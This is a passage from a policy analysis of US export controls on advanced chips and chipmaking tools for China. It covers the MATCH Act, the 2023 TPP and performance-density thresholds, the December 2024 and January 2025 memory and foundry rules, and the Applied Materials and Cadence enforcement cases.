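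Yearly approvals give the companies a reason to buy equipment early. Wang (2026), in *Samsung, SK Hynix step up China NAND upgrades*, reports that both are increasing equipment spending at their Chinese flash-memory plants through 2027, while access to Western tools becomes less predictable. Yearly approvals also let the companies and Washington bargain. SK Hynix has been considering a $45 billion memory investment in New York, and according to the Congressional Research Service, it reportedly said it would invest in the United States only if Washington approved tools for an expansion in China. Wang (2026), in *US chip curbs on China complicate SK Hynix's US$45 billion NAND plan*, reports that as of early November, Washington was withholding the American equipment the company wanted for its Dalian plant. A year-end deadline for an American tax incentive added to the pressure on the company.

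Washington has less reason to restrict this kind of factory than to restrict SMIC. Denying Samsung tools would reduce memory production in China, but it would also hurt an ally's company and might leave more of the market to Chinese memory makers.

### The bill to make allies match

McGuire wants the United States to suspend the exemptions for all 33 countries and restore them only for those that fully match US controls. If a country could not or would not match them, BIS would apply the American rule to whatever that country's own rules left out. McGuire would also extend the servicing restrictions to foreign engineers and stop allied parts from reaching Chinese toolmakers.

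McGuire cites Russia as the precedent, because in 2022 Washington applied its product rules broadly and exempted countries that adopted similar controls. The comparison is more useful as a legal model than as a political one, because the allies wanted to punish Russia for invading Ukraine, while the Dutch government does not think new restrictions on China are needed. McGuire also points out that American toolmakers slowed their sales to restricted factories after the December 2024 rule. This shows that the rule affected American firms, but it is weaker evidence of how ASML would respond if the Dutch government opposed the rule.

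In April 2026 members of both parties introduced a bill based on much the same idea, the Multilateral Alignment of Technology Controls on Hardware (MATCH) Act (H.R. 8170 and S. 4281). Tom's Hardware's *Congress moves to strip the DoC of chip-export discretion* reports that the original version would have banned exports of DUV machines to all of China and named five Chinese chip companies as restricted by law. Allies would have had 150 days to adopt equivalent controls. BIS would then have had to extend American jurisdiction to all allied chipmaking tools built with American technology, according to *Multilateral Alignment of Technology Controls on Hardware (MATCH) Act* (2026), an endorsement of the bill by the advocacy group FDD Action.

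The sponsors argue that the current rules favour foreign competitors. Pete Ricketts, a Republican senator from Nebraska, said that weaker allied controls put "American companies last" (Senator Ricketts's office, 2026). He also complained that Beijing uses front companies to get around restrictions on named buyers. This is a good argument for controls that cover all of China, whatever the allies do.

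The bill's similarity to McGuire's proposal is only weak evidence that the testimony influenced it. McGuire testified to a subcommittee of the House Foreign Affairs Committee in November 2025, and the full committee approved the bill in 2026. But McGuire also endorsed an October 2025 report by the House's select committee on China and said it contained many of the same recommendations, so the bill's sponsors could have taken the idea from that report instead.

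The Dutch government objects mainly to another country deciding its export policy. Trade minister Sjoerd Sjoerdsma told parliament that the Netherlands "will not be dictated to" and said the US bill could leave ASML unable to do business in China at all (Quell, *Trade minister hits out at US bill to curb ASML sales*, 2026). Prime Minister Rob Jetten called the bill unnecessary given existing rules and agreements (ABC News, *Dutch minister heads to Washington in last-ditch bid to halt ban*, 2026). Beijing has also objected, and ASML has warned Dutch members of parliament that the curbs could backfire and provoke Chinese retaliation.

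The financial risk to ASML seems manageable. ABC News cites an estimate by the research firm Morningstar that the bill threatened 5 to 7 billion euros of sales in China, or about 15 to 21 percent of the company's 2025 revenue of 32.7 billion euros. Morningstar added that ASML could probably sell most of the affected machines elsewhere because demand is strong. The effect of retaliation is harder to estimate, and the Dutch would still object to American control over their exports even if ASML lost no money.

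The House and Senate drafts of the annual defence bill, released on December 8, 2026, both contain the MATCH Act's provisions in identical language, according to *Jetten says Europe must decide ‘our own economic future’ on MATCH Act* (Stan, 2026). The drafts keep the 150-day deadline and require licences for servicing equipment at Chinese chip factories. They exempt factories in China owned by non-Chinese companies, including Samsung, SK Hynix and TSMC. The rules would expire after five years.

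The expiry date weakens one of supporters' main reasons for favoring the bill. ChinaTalk's *Will the MATCH Act Change Chip Controls?*, written about an earlier version of the bill, stressed that a statute would make the controls almost permanent, whereas an administration can change BIS rules at any time. Five years is still longer than a presidential term, and long enough to affect how a factory plans its equipment purchases.

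Sjoerdsma flew to Washington on December 9 to lobby against the provisions. Congress had not yet voted on the defence bill, but a vote was possible that week.

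## The rule of October 2023 and the chips Nvidia redesigned for China

While Washington was pressing the Netherlands and Japan over chipmaking tools, Chinese companies were legally buying AI chips that differed from the banned ones mainly in how fast they exchanged data. On October 25, 2023, BIS published two rules, one on chips and supercomputers and one on tools, and most of their provisions took effect on November 17. Under the chip rule, license applications to export the A800 and H800 to China, which Nvidia had designed to fit the 2022 limits, faced a presumption of denial. Nvidia soon had another chip, the H20, that fit the new limits.

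### How slower links got round the 2022 rule

Because the 2022 rule caught only chips that exceeded its limits for both computing power and link speed, Nvidia could escape it by slowing the links alone. It had done this to the A100 to make the A800, and it did the same to the H100 to make the H800. According to CSIS's *Where the Chips Fall*, the H800's links ran at 300 gigabytes per second, half the limit. (Other accounts give 400.)

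The H800 was the bigger problem for Washington because it was as fast as the H100 at the calculations used in AI. Engineers can avoid much of the delay that slow links between chips cause in training by having the chips calculate and communicate at the same time. The Chinese company DeepSeek later trained a leading model on H800s.

CSIS blames two misjudgements by the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS). BIS put too much weight on link speed, which manufacturers could understate or make adjustable after the sale, and it underestimated what a buyer could do with large numbers of weaker chips. This is partly hindsight, since CSIS published its analysis after BIS had rewritten the controls twice. But BIS had reached a similar view by October 2023, when it wrote that it had learned of additional chips with "nearly comparable AI model training capability".

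### The two new measures

BIS dropped the link test for AI chips and kept the one for computing power, which it now called total processing performance (TPP). Commenters had complained that the industry had no agreed definition of an "operation", so BIS published an exact formula:

TPP = 2 × trillions of multiply-and-add steps per second × bit length of the numbers multiplied

AI chips spend most of their time multiplying two numbers and adding a third. The industry counts this as two operations, which is why the formula starts with a 2. Manufacturers often advertise higher speeds for "sparse" calculations, in which the chip skips zeros, but BIS ignores those speeds.

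The other measure, performance density, was new. It is TPP divided by the chip's area in square millimetres. Only silicon with advanced, non-planar transistors counts towards the area, so a designer cannot lower the density by adding cheap silicon of an older type.

BIS combined the two measures as follows for data-centre chips going to China.

| TPP | Performance density | What the seller must do |
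|---|---|---|
| 4,800 or more | Any | Get a licence (presumption of denial) |
| 1,600 to under 4,800 | 5.92 or more | Get a licence (presumption of denial) |
| 2,400 to under 4,800 | 1.6 to under 5.92 | Notify BIS in advance |
| 1,600 to under 2,400 | 3.2 to under 5.92 | Notify BIS in advance |
| Anything else | | Nothing under this entry |

Under the October 2023 rule, a chip with a computing score between 1,600 and 4,800 needs a licence only if it also has a high performance density. CSIS oversimplifies the change by describing it as a cut in the computing limit from 4,800 to 1,600.

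Dropping the link test was enough to catch both the A800 and the H800, since each had a TPP above 4,800. BIS added the density test to prevent another workaround, using more small chips to get the same total power. Suppose a designer has an 800-square-millimetre chip with a TPP of 6,000. If computing power were the only test, the designer could split it into three chips with a TPP of 2,000 each and sell them without a licence. But each chip would still have a density of 7.5, so it would need a licence under the new rule. Splitting the design into four would avoid the licence requirement, because each chip would have a TPP of 1,500, below the lowest threshold, but the buyer would have to connect more chips to do the same work.

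Like the 2022 limits, the 5.92 figure was probably based on Nvidia's A100, whose area of 826 square millimetres gives it a performance density of about 6.0.

For chips in the middle rows of the table, BIS created an exception called Notified Advanced Computing. The seller tells BIS about a planned export to China, and BIS and the other departments have 25 days to review it. If none of them objects, the seller can ship without a licence. The exception does not cover sales to military users. BIS expected about 3,000 notifications a year. It also said it had received fewer than the 1,700 licence applications it had predicted for the first year of the 2022 controls.

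Chips not "designed or marketed" for data centres are exempt if their TPP is below 4,800, whatever their performance density. At 4,800 or above, the seller can use the notification procedure. BIS made this distinction to avoid restricting more and more consumer products as ordinary chips improved. The test is weak because it depends on the maker's intentions, and a buyer can still put gaming cards in a server. BIS asked the public how to define these chips better.

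### Three Nvidia chips under the new test

The figures below are based on Nvidia's published or reported specifications.

| Chip | TPP | Area (mm²) | Performance density | Result for China |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| H800 | 15,832 | 814 | 19.4 | Licence, presumption of denial |
| H20 | 2,368 | 814 | 2.9 | No licence |
| RTX 4090 (gaming card) | 5,285 | 609 | 8.7 | Advance notice |

The H800 can perform about 989.5 trillion multiply-and-add steps per second on 8-bit numbers, so its TPP is 2 × 989.5 × 8 = 15,832. Its TPP and density are both more than three times their respective limits, and its slower links no longer exempted it from the controls.

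Nvidia reportedly made the H20 from the same silicon as the H100 and switched off much of its computing power. The H20 performs about 148 trillion 8-bit multiply-and-add steps per second, which gives a TPP of 2 × 148 × 8 = 2,368, about 1 percent below the 2,400 threshold. A chip below that threshold is covered by the rule only if its density is at least 3.2. The H20's density is 2.9 because it has so little computing power for such a large chip. With 2 percent more computing power, the H20 would have needed advance notice, and the departments could have objected.

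The end of the link test also let Nvidia give the H20 links that run at 900 gigabytes per second, as fast as the H100's and more than twice as fast as the A800's. The H20's memory reportedly delivers 4 terabytes of data per second, compared with 3.35 for the H100, and BIS measured neither memory speed nor memory size. The H20 is therefore much weaker than the H100 for training models but fairly good at running finished ones, where the chip often spends more time waiting for data from memory than calculating. CSIS lists the failure to cover memory among the gaps that remained after 2023.

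The RTX 4090, a gaming card, has more computing power on paper than the A100, but the 2022 rule did not cover it because it lacks fast links. Its TPP was over the new rule's limit of 4,800, though as a consumer product it qualified for the notification procedure. Nvidia then made a slightly slower card for China, the RTX 4090 D, with a TPP of about 4,700, which needed neither a licence nor a notification. If Nvidia had marketed the RTX 4090 D for data centres, its density of 7.7 would have put it under a presumption of denial.

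### The argument over the line

Officials argued for months about how powerful a chip Nvidia could still sell to China, according to four former officials who spoke to The Wire China. A single unnamed source said that Commerce, led by Gina Raimondo, proposed allowing a chip "basically equivalent" to the A800, and that the White House and the other three agencies rejected this. That account fits Raimondo's position in 2022, when she leaned towards the Treasury's preference for narrower controls. She did support other parts of the 2023 tightening, including the wider geographic reach.

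If the account is right, Commerce wanted to allow chips with about twice the computing power of the H20 that Nvidia ended up selling. That difference matters, but a Chinese company with enough money and electricity could have made up for it by buying twice as many chips.

In one reply to commenters in the published rule, BIS wrote that it was keeping the link-speed test, but the new entry for AI chips has no such test. The reply may be left over from an earlier draft, which would suggest that officials decided late to drop the test, or it may be a mistake.

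Raimondo took a harder line in public, telling Nvidia at the Reagan National Defense Forum that if it redesigned a chip around a cut-off so that China could use it for AI, "I'm going to control it the very next day". But BIS had taken about a year to deal with the A800, and it did not require a licence for the H20 until April 2025, according to the Congressional Research Service. Nvidia had broken no law, because it designed its products to comply with the limit BIS had published. Thea Kendler, who oversaw export licensing at BIS under Biden, told The Wire China that "we did the best we could with the information we had" and that the information kept changing.

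### Subsidiaries and third countries

The 2022 chip controls covered exports to China, and BIS added Macau in January 2023. But a Chinese company could still have a foreign subsidiary buy the chips and install them in a data centre abroad. BIS cited credible public reports that Chinese companies were doing this.

The new rule requires a licence to sell a controlled chip to any company with its headquarters or ultimate parent in China, wherever the chip is going. It also extends the licence requirement to 43 more destinations, by CSIS's count. BIS chose countries that were under a US arms embargo or that it already listed as national security or missile technology concerns, and left out close partners.

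A French cloud company that wants to install H100s in the United Arab Emirates, one of the added countries, needs a licence, but BIS presumes approval. If a Chinese cloud company's subsidiary orders the same chips to install there, BIS presumes denial. The Chinese company would also need a licence to install them in Germany, where the French company would not.

The rule did not stop the Chinese company from renting the French company's chips over the internet. One commenter pointed out that Chinese users could move their computing to rented machines abroad. BIS replied that it shared this concern, and asked cloud providers how they might identify customers who were developing large AI models. A January 2025 rule was meant to restrict such access, but the government never applied it. BIS issued new controls on remote access in November 2026.

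BIS also gave foundries a warning sign to help them spot orders for Chinese AI chips. A foundry should be suspicious if a company based in China orders a chip with more than 50 billion transistors that will be combined with high-bandwidth memory. The foundry can estimate the transistor count from the chip's area and the manufacturing process. It must then establish that the chip is outside the controls or apply for a licence. Because this was guidance, its effect still depended largely on how closely the foundry looked at its customer.

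### Changes to the tool controls

The companion rule, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Export Controls on Semiconductor Manufacturing Items* (2023), added types of tool to the list and extended the controls, which had covered exports to China and Macau, to all countries under a US arms embargo. It also introduced the zero de minimis threshold that brought some Dutch lithography machines under US law.

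Other changes loosened the controls for American and allied companies. BIS eased the ban on American staff for those employed by companies based in the United States or closely allied countries. It also let toolmakers in those countries keep buying certain parts from China until the end of 2025 while they looked for other suppliers. Commenters had warned that foreign companies were starting to "design out" American products to escape the controls, and BIS presented its revisions partly as a response.

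Many commenters objected that the United States had acted alone, although Congress had written a preference for multilateral controls into the 2018 Act. BIS replied that the security concerns were too urgent to wait for agreement in the Wassenaar Arrangement. It described the controls as coming "in anticipation of" that agreement, but Russia's membership in the Arrangement made agreement unlikely.

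### Did outside critics supply the changes?

BIS received 43 relevant comments on the 2022 rule, and its replies show that some of them changed technical details of the text. One commenter pointed out that the controls covered machines that deposit cobalt with an electric current but missed "electroless" machines, which can do so without one, and BIS added them. Another argued that a control on tungsten tools was a mistake because factories had used such machines for more than two decades to make chips of 90 nanometres and larger, and BIS narrowed the description.

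There is also strong evidence that industry helped define TPP. BIS says its technical advisory committees, through which companies advise it, worked extensively on the new entry for AI chips, and that it worked closely with one of them on the formula. But this does not show that companies decided where the limit should be.

The evidence that outsiders influenced the main decisions is weaker. BIS sorted the comments on the chip rule, along with general comments, into 78 topics, and none includes a request to drop the link test or add one for density. One commenter asked only for a clearer definition of link speed. BIS wrote that its concerns came to light through "open-source reporting, public comments, and the intelligence community", but it named no think tank or independent analyst.

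The think-tank papers of 2020 to 2022 do not fill this gap. Gregory Allen, writing for CSIS, explained the link test as a way to spare chips for games consoles. Rasser and Wolf's main criticisms concerned tools, parts and engineers. In its papers, CSET had favoured selling chips to ordinary Chinese companies, so the new rule moved further from that advice. CSIS published its detailed critique of the link test too late to influence the 2023 rule.

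Former CSET researchers had led the White House work on the 2022 controls, and the White House was on the winning side of the argument over the A800. This is middle-grade evidence of their general influence, but it does not show who thought of performance density. BIS hardly needed a research paper to discover the problem with the link-speed limit, because Nvidia was openly selling chips that demonstrated it.

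BIS still considered limiting the links between chips. It asked for ideas about chips that could train small and medium-sized models but not the largest ones. In its example, a group of up to 256 AI chips could exchange data freely, but data entering or leaving the group would be limited to 1 gigabyte per second. Tamper-resistant hardware in each chip would check that the others belonged to the group. BIS said it could exempt such products from the controls if the restrictions were hard to defeat. This would have kept the logic of the 2022 test while making it harder for buyers to get around the limit by adding more chips.

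### Nvidia's case against any line

Nvidia objects to the controls themselves, whatever threshold BIS sets. In a 2025 statement to The Wire China, a spokesperson said that commercial chip sales are no more of a security threat than "uncontrolled products like commercial jetliners and consumer pickup trucks". The company also said that the controls had reduced American tax receipts by billions and made Huawei richer while achieving nothing.

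Some commenters on the 2022 rule had made this argument in more detail. One cited research showing that Chinese military systems mostly use older chips made in China, which American controls hardly affect. BIS conceded this was true of some weapons, but said advanced chips were critical for hypersonic missiles and for the supercomputers that help to design weapons. Its answer supports controls on military buyers more clearly than controls on every company in China. BIS justified the wider controls by citing China's policy of sharing civilian technology with the military, which it said made purely civilian sales hard to identify.

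The comparison with trucks is also weaker for AI chips that customers buy by the thousand. More trucks can carry more goods, but a large enough group of AI chips can train a model that a small group could not train in any reasonable time. If such models matter for security, the total computing power that China can buy matters too.

Nvidia lost sales to the controls, but the loss is easy to exaggerate. Its revenue from China nearly tripled between 2022 and 2024, helped by the redesigned chips, while China's share of its total revenue fell from 21 to 13 percent because sales elsewhere grew faster. Nvidia has a stronger case that the controls help Huawei. BIS accepted in 2023 that they might give Chinese suppliers an opening, and said it had tried to restrict key products that China could not make itself. A Chinese company that cannot buy an H800 has a reason to buy from Huawei instead, but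 Huawei can sell only as many chips as it can supply, and the controls on tools and foundries were meant to keep that supply small.

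## The rules of December 2024 and January 2025 on memory, tools and foundries

By late 2024, Huawei was clearly getting much of what it needed for AI chips from abroad. According to CSIS's *Understanding the Biden Administration’s Updated Export Controls*, Huawei designed its Ascend chips itself, but TSMC had been making processors for them in Taiwan, and the high-bandwidth memory (HBM) came mostly from Samsung in South Korea. SMIC, Huawei's manufacturer in China, was still getting foreign chipmaking tools.

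BIS responded in the last weeks of the Biden administration. On December 2, 2024, it restricted memory and more chipmaking tools, and added 140 names to the Entity List. On January 16, 2025, it changed what foundries must check before they make an advanced chip for a customer.

### Memory for AI chips

HBM keeps an AI chip from sitting idle while it waits for data. According to CSIS, it raises the speed of data transfer more than 130-fold, from 25 gigabytes per second with ordinary memory to 3.35 terabytes per second. Dylan Patel, who runs the research firm SemiAnalysis, has estimated that HBM makes up about half the manufacturing cost of an Nvidia AI chip. In 2023 SK Hynix had 53 percent of the HBM market, Samsung 38 percent and Micron 9 percent.

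The 2022 and 2023 controls on AI chips covered processors but not memory sold separately, so Chinese designers could buy high-bandwidth memory (HBM) and attach it to their own processors. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Foreign-Produced Direct Product Rule Additions, and Refinements to Controls for Advanced Computing* (2024) closed this gap with a new measure, memory bandwidth density, which is a memory stack's bandwidth in gigabytes per second divided by its area in square millimetres. A stack with a density above 2 needs a licence for China, and every HBM stack then in production was above 2. BIS chose density over bandwidth alone because a chip designer could otherwise get around the limit by using more small stacks at little extra cost.

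Consider a stack that delivers 300 gigabytes per second from 100 square millimetres. Its density is 3, so it needs a licence. But BIS also created an exception for stacks below 3.3, which a company based in the United States or an allied country can ship to China without a licence on these conditions:

- The company that designed the finished chip buys the memory directly, with no distributor in between.
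- The memory goes straight to the packaging plant.
- The finished chip generally stays below the limits for AI chips.

If a Chinese company does the packaging, it must send the finished chips back to the memory seller, which counts the memory stacks in them. If more than 1 percent of the stacks are missing, the seller must find out why before shipping any more.

The 3.3 figure is the ceiling for the exception, though CSIS gives it as the point where the controls begin. In practice the exception lets China buy only HBM2, which dates from 2016, and officials confirmed to CSIS that they intended this. License applications for newer memory face a presumption of denial if the buyer is Chinese. The control also applies to Samsung and SK Hynix, because they use American equipment, and to Chinese companies' subsidiaries anywhere in the world.

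The control does not cover memory that is already joined to a processor. Nvidia could therefore keep selling China the H20, which used a newer generation of memory than Huawei could now legally buy. Ege Erdil of Epoch AI, a research group, wanted BIS to ban the H20 too, arguing that it was poor value for training the most advanced models but not for running them.

BIS also tried to stop China from making its own HBM, which is a stack of DRAM chips with vertical connections through them. It restricted the etching tools that make those connections and rewrote the definition of advanced DRAM. The 2022 definition was based on the spacing of the circuit lines, so a factory could fit in more memory without crossing the limit by redesigning the cells or stacking the chips. The new definition was based on the area of each memory cell and the amount of memory per square millimetre.

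BIS took its December 2024 limits for DRAM from an industry roadmap based on a theoretical model, and they left out some real chips of the generation it wanted to cover. In January 2025 it raised the cell-area limit from 0.0019 to 0.0026 square micrometres and lowered the density limit from 0.288 to 0.20 gigabits per square millimetre, which brought in more DRAM factories.

### How restricted factories kept buying tools

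The 2022 limits on supplying advanced factories depended on what the seller knew, and buyers exploited this. Industry sources told CSIS that SMIC, Huawei and YMTC had bought American equipment through shell companies and partner firms. According to CSIS, several chip factories linked to Huawei, including SwaySure, PXT and Qingdao Si'En, faced few or no restrictions because they passed as independent companies.

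Other buyers allegedly lied about what the tools were for. SemiAnalysis argued that SMIC was ordering tools for 28-nanometre production and using them to make 7-nanometre chips, and that some people at the toolmakers might be "turning a blind eye". This is plausible because most of the tools can be used for both. At one site, a bridge with an automated track carried wafers between an advanced SMIC factory and an older one, so a tool delivered to the older factory could process wafers from the advanced one.

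American toolmakers could also still ship some machines legally from their plants in Singapore and Malaysia, as long as no Americans were involved.

### Two product rules and a zero threshold

In December 2024 BIS wrote two new versions of the foreign direct product rule. One covers the advanced tools that already needed a licence for all of China when they came from the United States. The other covers a much longer list of tools, including many that also make older chips, but only for 16 named companies. In January 2025 BIS extended this second rule to any Chinese factory that makes advanced logic chips or DRAM, whether or not it is named.

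Under both rules, one chip made with American equipment can be enough to bring a foreign tool under US control. BIS concluded that such equipment is so common in chip factories that sellers should assume any chip was made with it unless they can show otherwise. Modern chipmaking tools all contain chips, so the rules can in principle reach every toolmaker, including Chinese ones. CSIS notes that Washington did not expect Chinese firms in China to comply. The rules work on American and allied companies, which have more to lose from breaking them.

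The zero de minimis threshold for tools containing an American chip covers the same tools and buyers as the product rule. Without it, a machine with an American controller chip might have avoided the controls, even though the product rule covered the same machine with a Taiwanese chip. Tools from the Netherlands, Japan and some other allies are largely exempt from these rules.

Most of the 140 companies that BIS added to the Entity List were Chinese toolmakers and their subsidiaries. The rest included chip factories and two investment firms, JAC Capital and Wise Road Capital, that had backed China's chip industry. Of the 16 companies under the wider product rule, nine were newly listed and seven were already on the list, according to *Commerce Significantly Expands Controls on Advanced Computing and Semiconductor Manufacturing Items* (2024), a summary by the law firm Morgan Lewis. Even for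 these 16, BIS generally reviews a licence application case by case if the buyer could get a foreign tool that does the same job and needs no American licence.

To make it harder for sellers to claim ignorance, BIS published eight more warning signs. A seller has to look into the matter before shipping if, for example:

- A factory that makes only older chips orders equipment designed for advanced ones.
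- A distributor with no factory orders a machine that the maker normally customises for the user.
- A new customer shares managers or senior engineers with a listed company, especially if it orders what that company used to buy.
- The factory is physically connected to one that makes advanced chips, as at the SMIC site with the bridge.

BIS also stated that a software licence key needs the same permission as the software it unlocks. A Chinese company that bought American chip-design software before it was listed may therefore need an export licence to renew its access.

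### How Huawei got chips from TSMC

TSMC had needed a licence to make chips for Huawei since 2020. Huawei got around this requirement by ordering through shell companies, and TSMC mass-produced processors for Ascend chips. In early November 2024 the US government ordered TSMC to stop shipping AI chips to China. CSIS argues that the controls would have been much more effective if the government had acted sooner.

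A foundry can be deceived in this way because it makes chips to a customer's design without necessarily knowing what the finished product can do. *Implementation of Additional Due Diligence Measures for Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits* (2025), from the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), explains that performance is hard to judge from a design file and that some contracts forbid the foundry to analyse the file. The customer can also take the bare chips to another company, which packages them into a more powerful product. The 2023 warning sign helped little because it applied only to chips with more than 50 billion transistors, and BIS had found that chips with fewer could exceed the AI limits.

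The January rule reversed the burden of proof. If a foundry or packaging company wants to ship a logic chip made at 16 or 14 nanometres or below, or with non-planar transistors, BIS now presumes that it is a controlled AI chip for data centres. There are three ways to overcome the presumption:

- **A trusted designer.** BIS began with a list of 33 approved companies, including Nvidia, Apple and Taiwan's MediaTek. Other designers based in Taiwan or certain allied countries could also qualify, as long as they had no Chinese parent and gave the foundry information to pass on to BIS.
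- **Packaging by the foundry.** The foundry packages the chip itself, outside China, and attests that the finished product has fewer than 30 billion transistors.
- **Packaging by a trusted company.** One of 24 approved packaging companies does the work and makes the same attestation.

For products without HBM, the limit rises to 35 billion transistors in 2027 and 40 billion from 2029.

The foundry estimates the number of transistors by multiplying the chip's area by the number its process fits into a square millimetre. If a Chinese designer orders a chip of 300 square millimetres on a process that fits 90 million, the estimate is 27 billion transistors, and the presumption no longer applies if TSMC packages the chip on its own in Taiwan. If TSMC puts two of these chips in one package, the total is 54 billion and the order needs a licence, which BIS would normally refuse. The designer also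 needs a licence, however small the chip, if a packaging company that is not on the list does the work, because no company involved is one that BIS trusts to vouch for the finished product.

This test is much better than asking customers what their chips can do, because a foundry knows its own process and can measure a chip. The rule was weaker on designers outside China. Until April 13, 2026, a go-between in Taiwan could qualify without US government vetting, though the foundry had to have it complete a questionnaire and report its orders every quarter. After that date, a designer needed to have BIS's approval or to have applied for it, and an application alone was enough for only 180 days.

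BIS presented the rule as a response to companies' requests for clearer guidance. It is uncertain how useful the rule has been in practice. In August 2026 a member of Congress was still calling on the government to enforce it, according to Tom's Hardware's *US lawmaker wants gov't to enforce regulation*. BIS also narrowed the rule that year.

### What BIS left out

The most surprising omission from the Entity List was CXMT, China's strongest maker of DRAM and one of two Chinese companies with a realistic chance of producing advanced HBM. The ban on selling HBM to China would achieve much less if China could make its own. Memory makers also depend less than processor makers on the most advanced lithography machines. Micron, the leading American memory producer, did not plan to use them until 2025.

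CSIS thinks CXMT was left off the Entity List for commercial reasons. The company was expanding fast and buying huge quantities of foreign tools, and toolmakers did not want to lose the orders. According to an unconfirmed report in DigiTimes Asia, Japan's government had argued strongly against a listing. If so, Washington may also have doubted that a listing would achieve much, since Japanese companies could have kept selling to CXMT. The stricter DRAM definition in January may have restricted CXMT anyway, although BIS did not name the company.

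BIS made an exception for another memory maker, XMC, a YMTC subsidiary and reportedly Huawei's main partner for producing HBM. XMC was one of the 16 companies under the strictest terms, but suppliers could still ship it less advanced equipment without a licence. They had to tell BIS 45 days in advance, report each installation and confirm every year that XMC was not using the equipment for advanced chips. CSIS objected that XMC could buy equipment for ordinary memory and convert it to HBM later, when BIS could no longer take it back. XMC was still worse off than before, when it was not on the list, but BIS treated it far more mildly than its parent company, which had been listed since December 2022. CSIS saw the exception as part of a wider reluctance to act against all of Huawei's factories.

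Chinese companies also had plenty of time to prepare. Reuters reported in late July 2024 that controls on HBM were likely, and by early August Chinese buyers were stockpiling it on a large scale. CXMT had reportedly started buying equipment to make HBM in February, soon after American commentators named HBM as a logical next target. BIS published the rule in December and gave companies until December 31 to comply with most of it. The yearly updates that officials had planned in 2022 were too slow to prevent stockpiling, because a buyer with enough money can build a large stockpile in a few months.

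### What researchers asked for

The table compares the rules with what outside researchers had pointed out or proposed.

| Issue | Researchers | BIS |
|---|---|---|
| HBM | American commentators named it as a likely target in early 2024 | Controlled from December 2024 |
| American tools made abroad | An earlier CSIS report described the growth of overseas plants | Two new product rules |
| Tools bought for older chips and used for advanced ones | SemiAnalysis said SMIC was deceiving suppliers | Eight warning signs and stricter terms for 16 companies |
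| CXMT | CSIS criticised its absence from the Entity List | Not listed, but a stricter DRAM definition in January |
| XMC | CSIS criticised the exception | Exception created in December |
| H20 | Erdil proposed a ban | No change in these rules |

The first three rows suggest influence but do not prove it. CSIS thinks the government took SemiAnalysis's claims seriously, because the warning signs deal with the same problem. In the January rule, BIS said it had drawn on press reports, public comments and "industry analysis", which could include SemiAnalysis, but it named no firm. BIS also had its own sources. The evidence is strongest for the listings, because BIS wrote that commenters had asked it to name the factories that make advanced chips and the companies helping China to build its own tools. As in 2020, the request was for help with compliance.

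CSIS published its criticism of the CXMT decision after the December rule came out, so the criticism could only have affected the January rule. BIS attributed the new DRAM numbers to its own further analysis of production data, and five weeks is a short time to change a rule in response to a think-tank report.

### Objections from industry and Beijing

The rules on memory and foundries hurt Nvidia's Chinese competitors and did not restrict its H20 chip, so Nvidia's usual complaint that the controls help those competitors is a weak objection to them. Toolmakers had more at stake, and they won some concessions. BIS omitted CXMT and, after talks with the industry, extended to the end of 2026 a permission that lets toolmakers obtain less sensitive parts from China. Industry sources also told CSIS that BIS had quietly allowed many more tool sales through advisory opinions, which are private letters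 that other departments generally do not review.

Beijing retaliated by banning exports of gallium, germanium and antimony to the United States and restricting graphite, according to the law firm Holland & Knight (2024). A week after the December rules, it also opened an antitrust investigation into Nvidia.

### Applied Materials and Cadence

BIS has only a few hundred people to oversee these exports, so it depends on companies to check their own customers. Two large settlements, both over sales made before the new rules, show how badly those checks can fail.

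Applied Materials makes ion implanters, which shoot charged particles into a wafer to change its electrical properties. It built the main modules in Gloucester, Massachusetts, and in spring 2020 began planning to move final assembly to South Korea in case Washington restricted customers such as SMIC. That September, the day after the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) sent its "is informed" letter about SMIC, a manager told staff to "go into hyper drive" on Korea, according to BIS's *Order Relating to Applied Materials Inc. and Applied Materials Korea* (2026).

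The company then sent partly built machines and the remaining parts to its Korean subsidiary, finished and tested the machines there, and shipped them to SMIC. It made 54 such shipments and attempted two more between November 2020 and July 2022. During that time it was also asking BIS for licences to ship the same kind of equipment directly, and it worried that foreign competitors would take the business if BIS refused.

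According to the law firm ArentFox Schiff, Applied Materials believed that assembly in Korea had made the machines foreign. BIS disagreed. It regarded the equipment as American throughout, so it did not need the new product rules. Those rules matter more for two other pieces of each machine, the outer enclosure and the unit that feeds in wafers. These pieces were made in Asia, and Applied Materials could legally send them to SMIC from Singapore.

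Applied Materials agreed in February 2026 to pay $252 million, which was twice the value of the shipments and the most the law allows, according to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Applied Materials to Pay $252 Million Penalty to BIS* (2026). The employees responsible have left the company. Applied Materials (2026) blamed a "misunderstanding" of the regulations, and TrendForce, citing Reuters, reported that the Justice Department and the Securities and Exchange Commission closed their own investigations without action. The penalty was the second highest BIS has ever imposed, but it came to about 1 percent of the company's 2022 revenue.

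The Cadence case involved plainer deceit. In February 2015 BIS listed China's National University of Defense Technology, whose supercomputers it linked to nuclear weapons research. Cadence, an American supplier of chip-design software, told its staff the same day that sales to the university would need a licence. Its Chinese subsidiary kept selling to the university under an alias, Central South CAD Center. According to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Cadence Design Systems Agrees To Plead Guilty And Pay Over $140 Million*, the head of sales in China told colleagues to use the alias in English and the university's real name only in Chinese characters. Employees installed hardware on the university's campus.

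Cadence stopped these sales in 2020 but then agreed to transfer the contracts to Phytium, another company with close ties to the university. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Cadence Design Systems to Pay $95 Million Penalty to BIS* (2025) values the sales to the alias at about $45 million. In July 2025, more than ten years after the university was listed, Cadence agreed to plead guilty to conspiracy and pay a net total of more than $140 million in criminal and civil penalties, about three times the value of those sales.

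## The AI Diffusion Rule, 2025–2026: worldwide licensing that was not enforced

In January 2025, the same week as its rule on foundries, BIS issued the Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion, a much broader rule that required a licence to send advanced AI chips to any country. Companies had until May 15 to comply with most of it. Two days before that deadline, the new Trump administration announced that it would rescind the rule and not enforce it in the meantime. BIS formally repealed it in November 2026.

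### Chips in third countries

A Chinese company that cannot buy an Nvidia H100 at home can still use one that somebody else has bought legally abroad. A smuggler can carry the chip into China, or the owner can leave it in a data centre in a country such as Malaysia and rent it out over the internet. The October 2023 rule covered sales to Chinese companies' foreign subsidiaries, but not rental.

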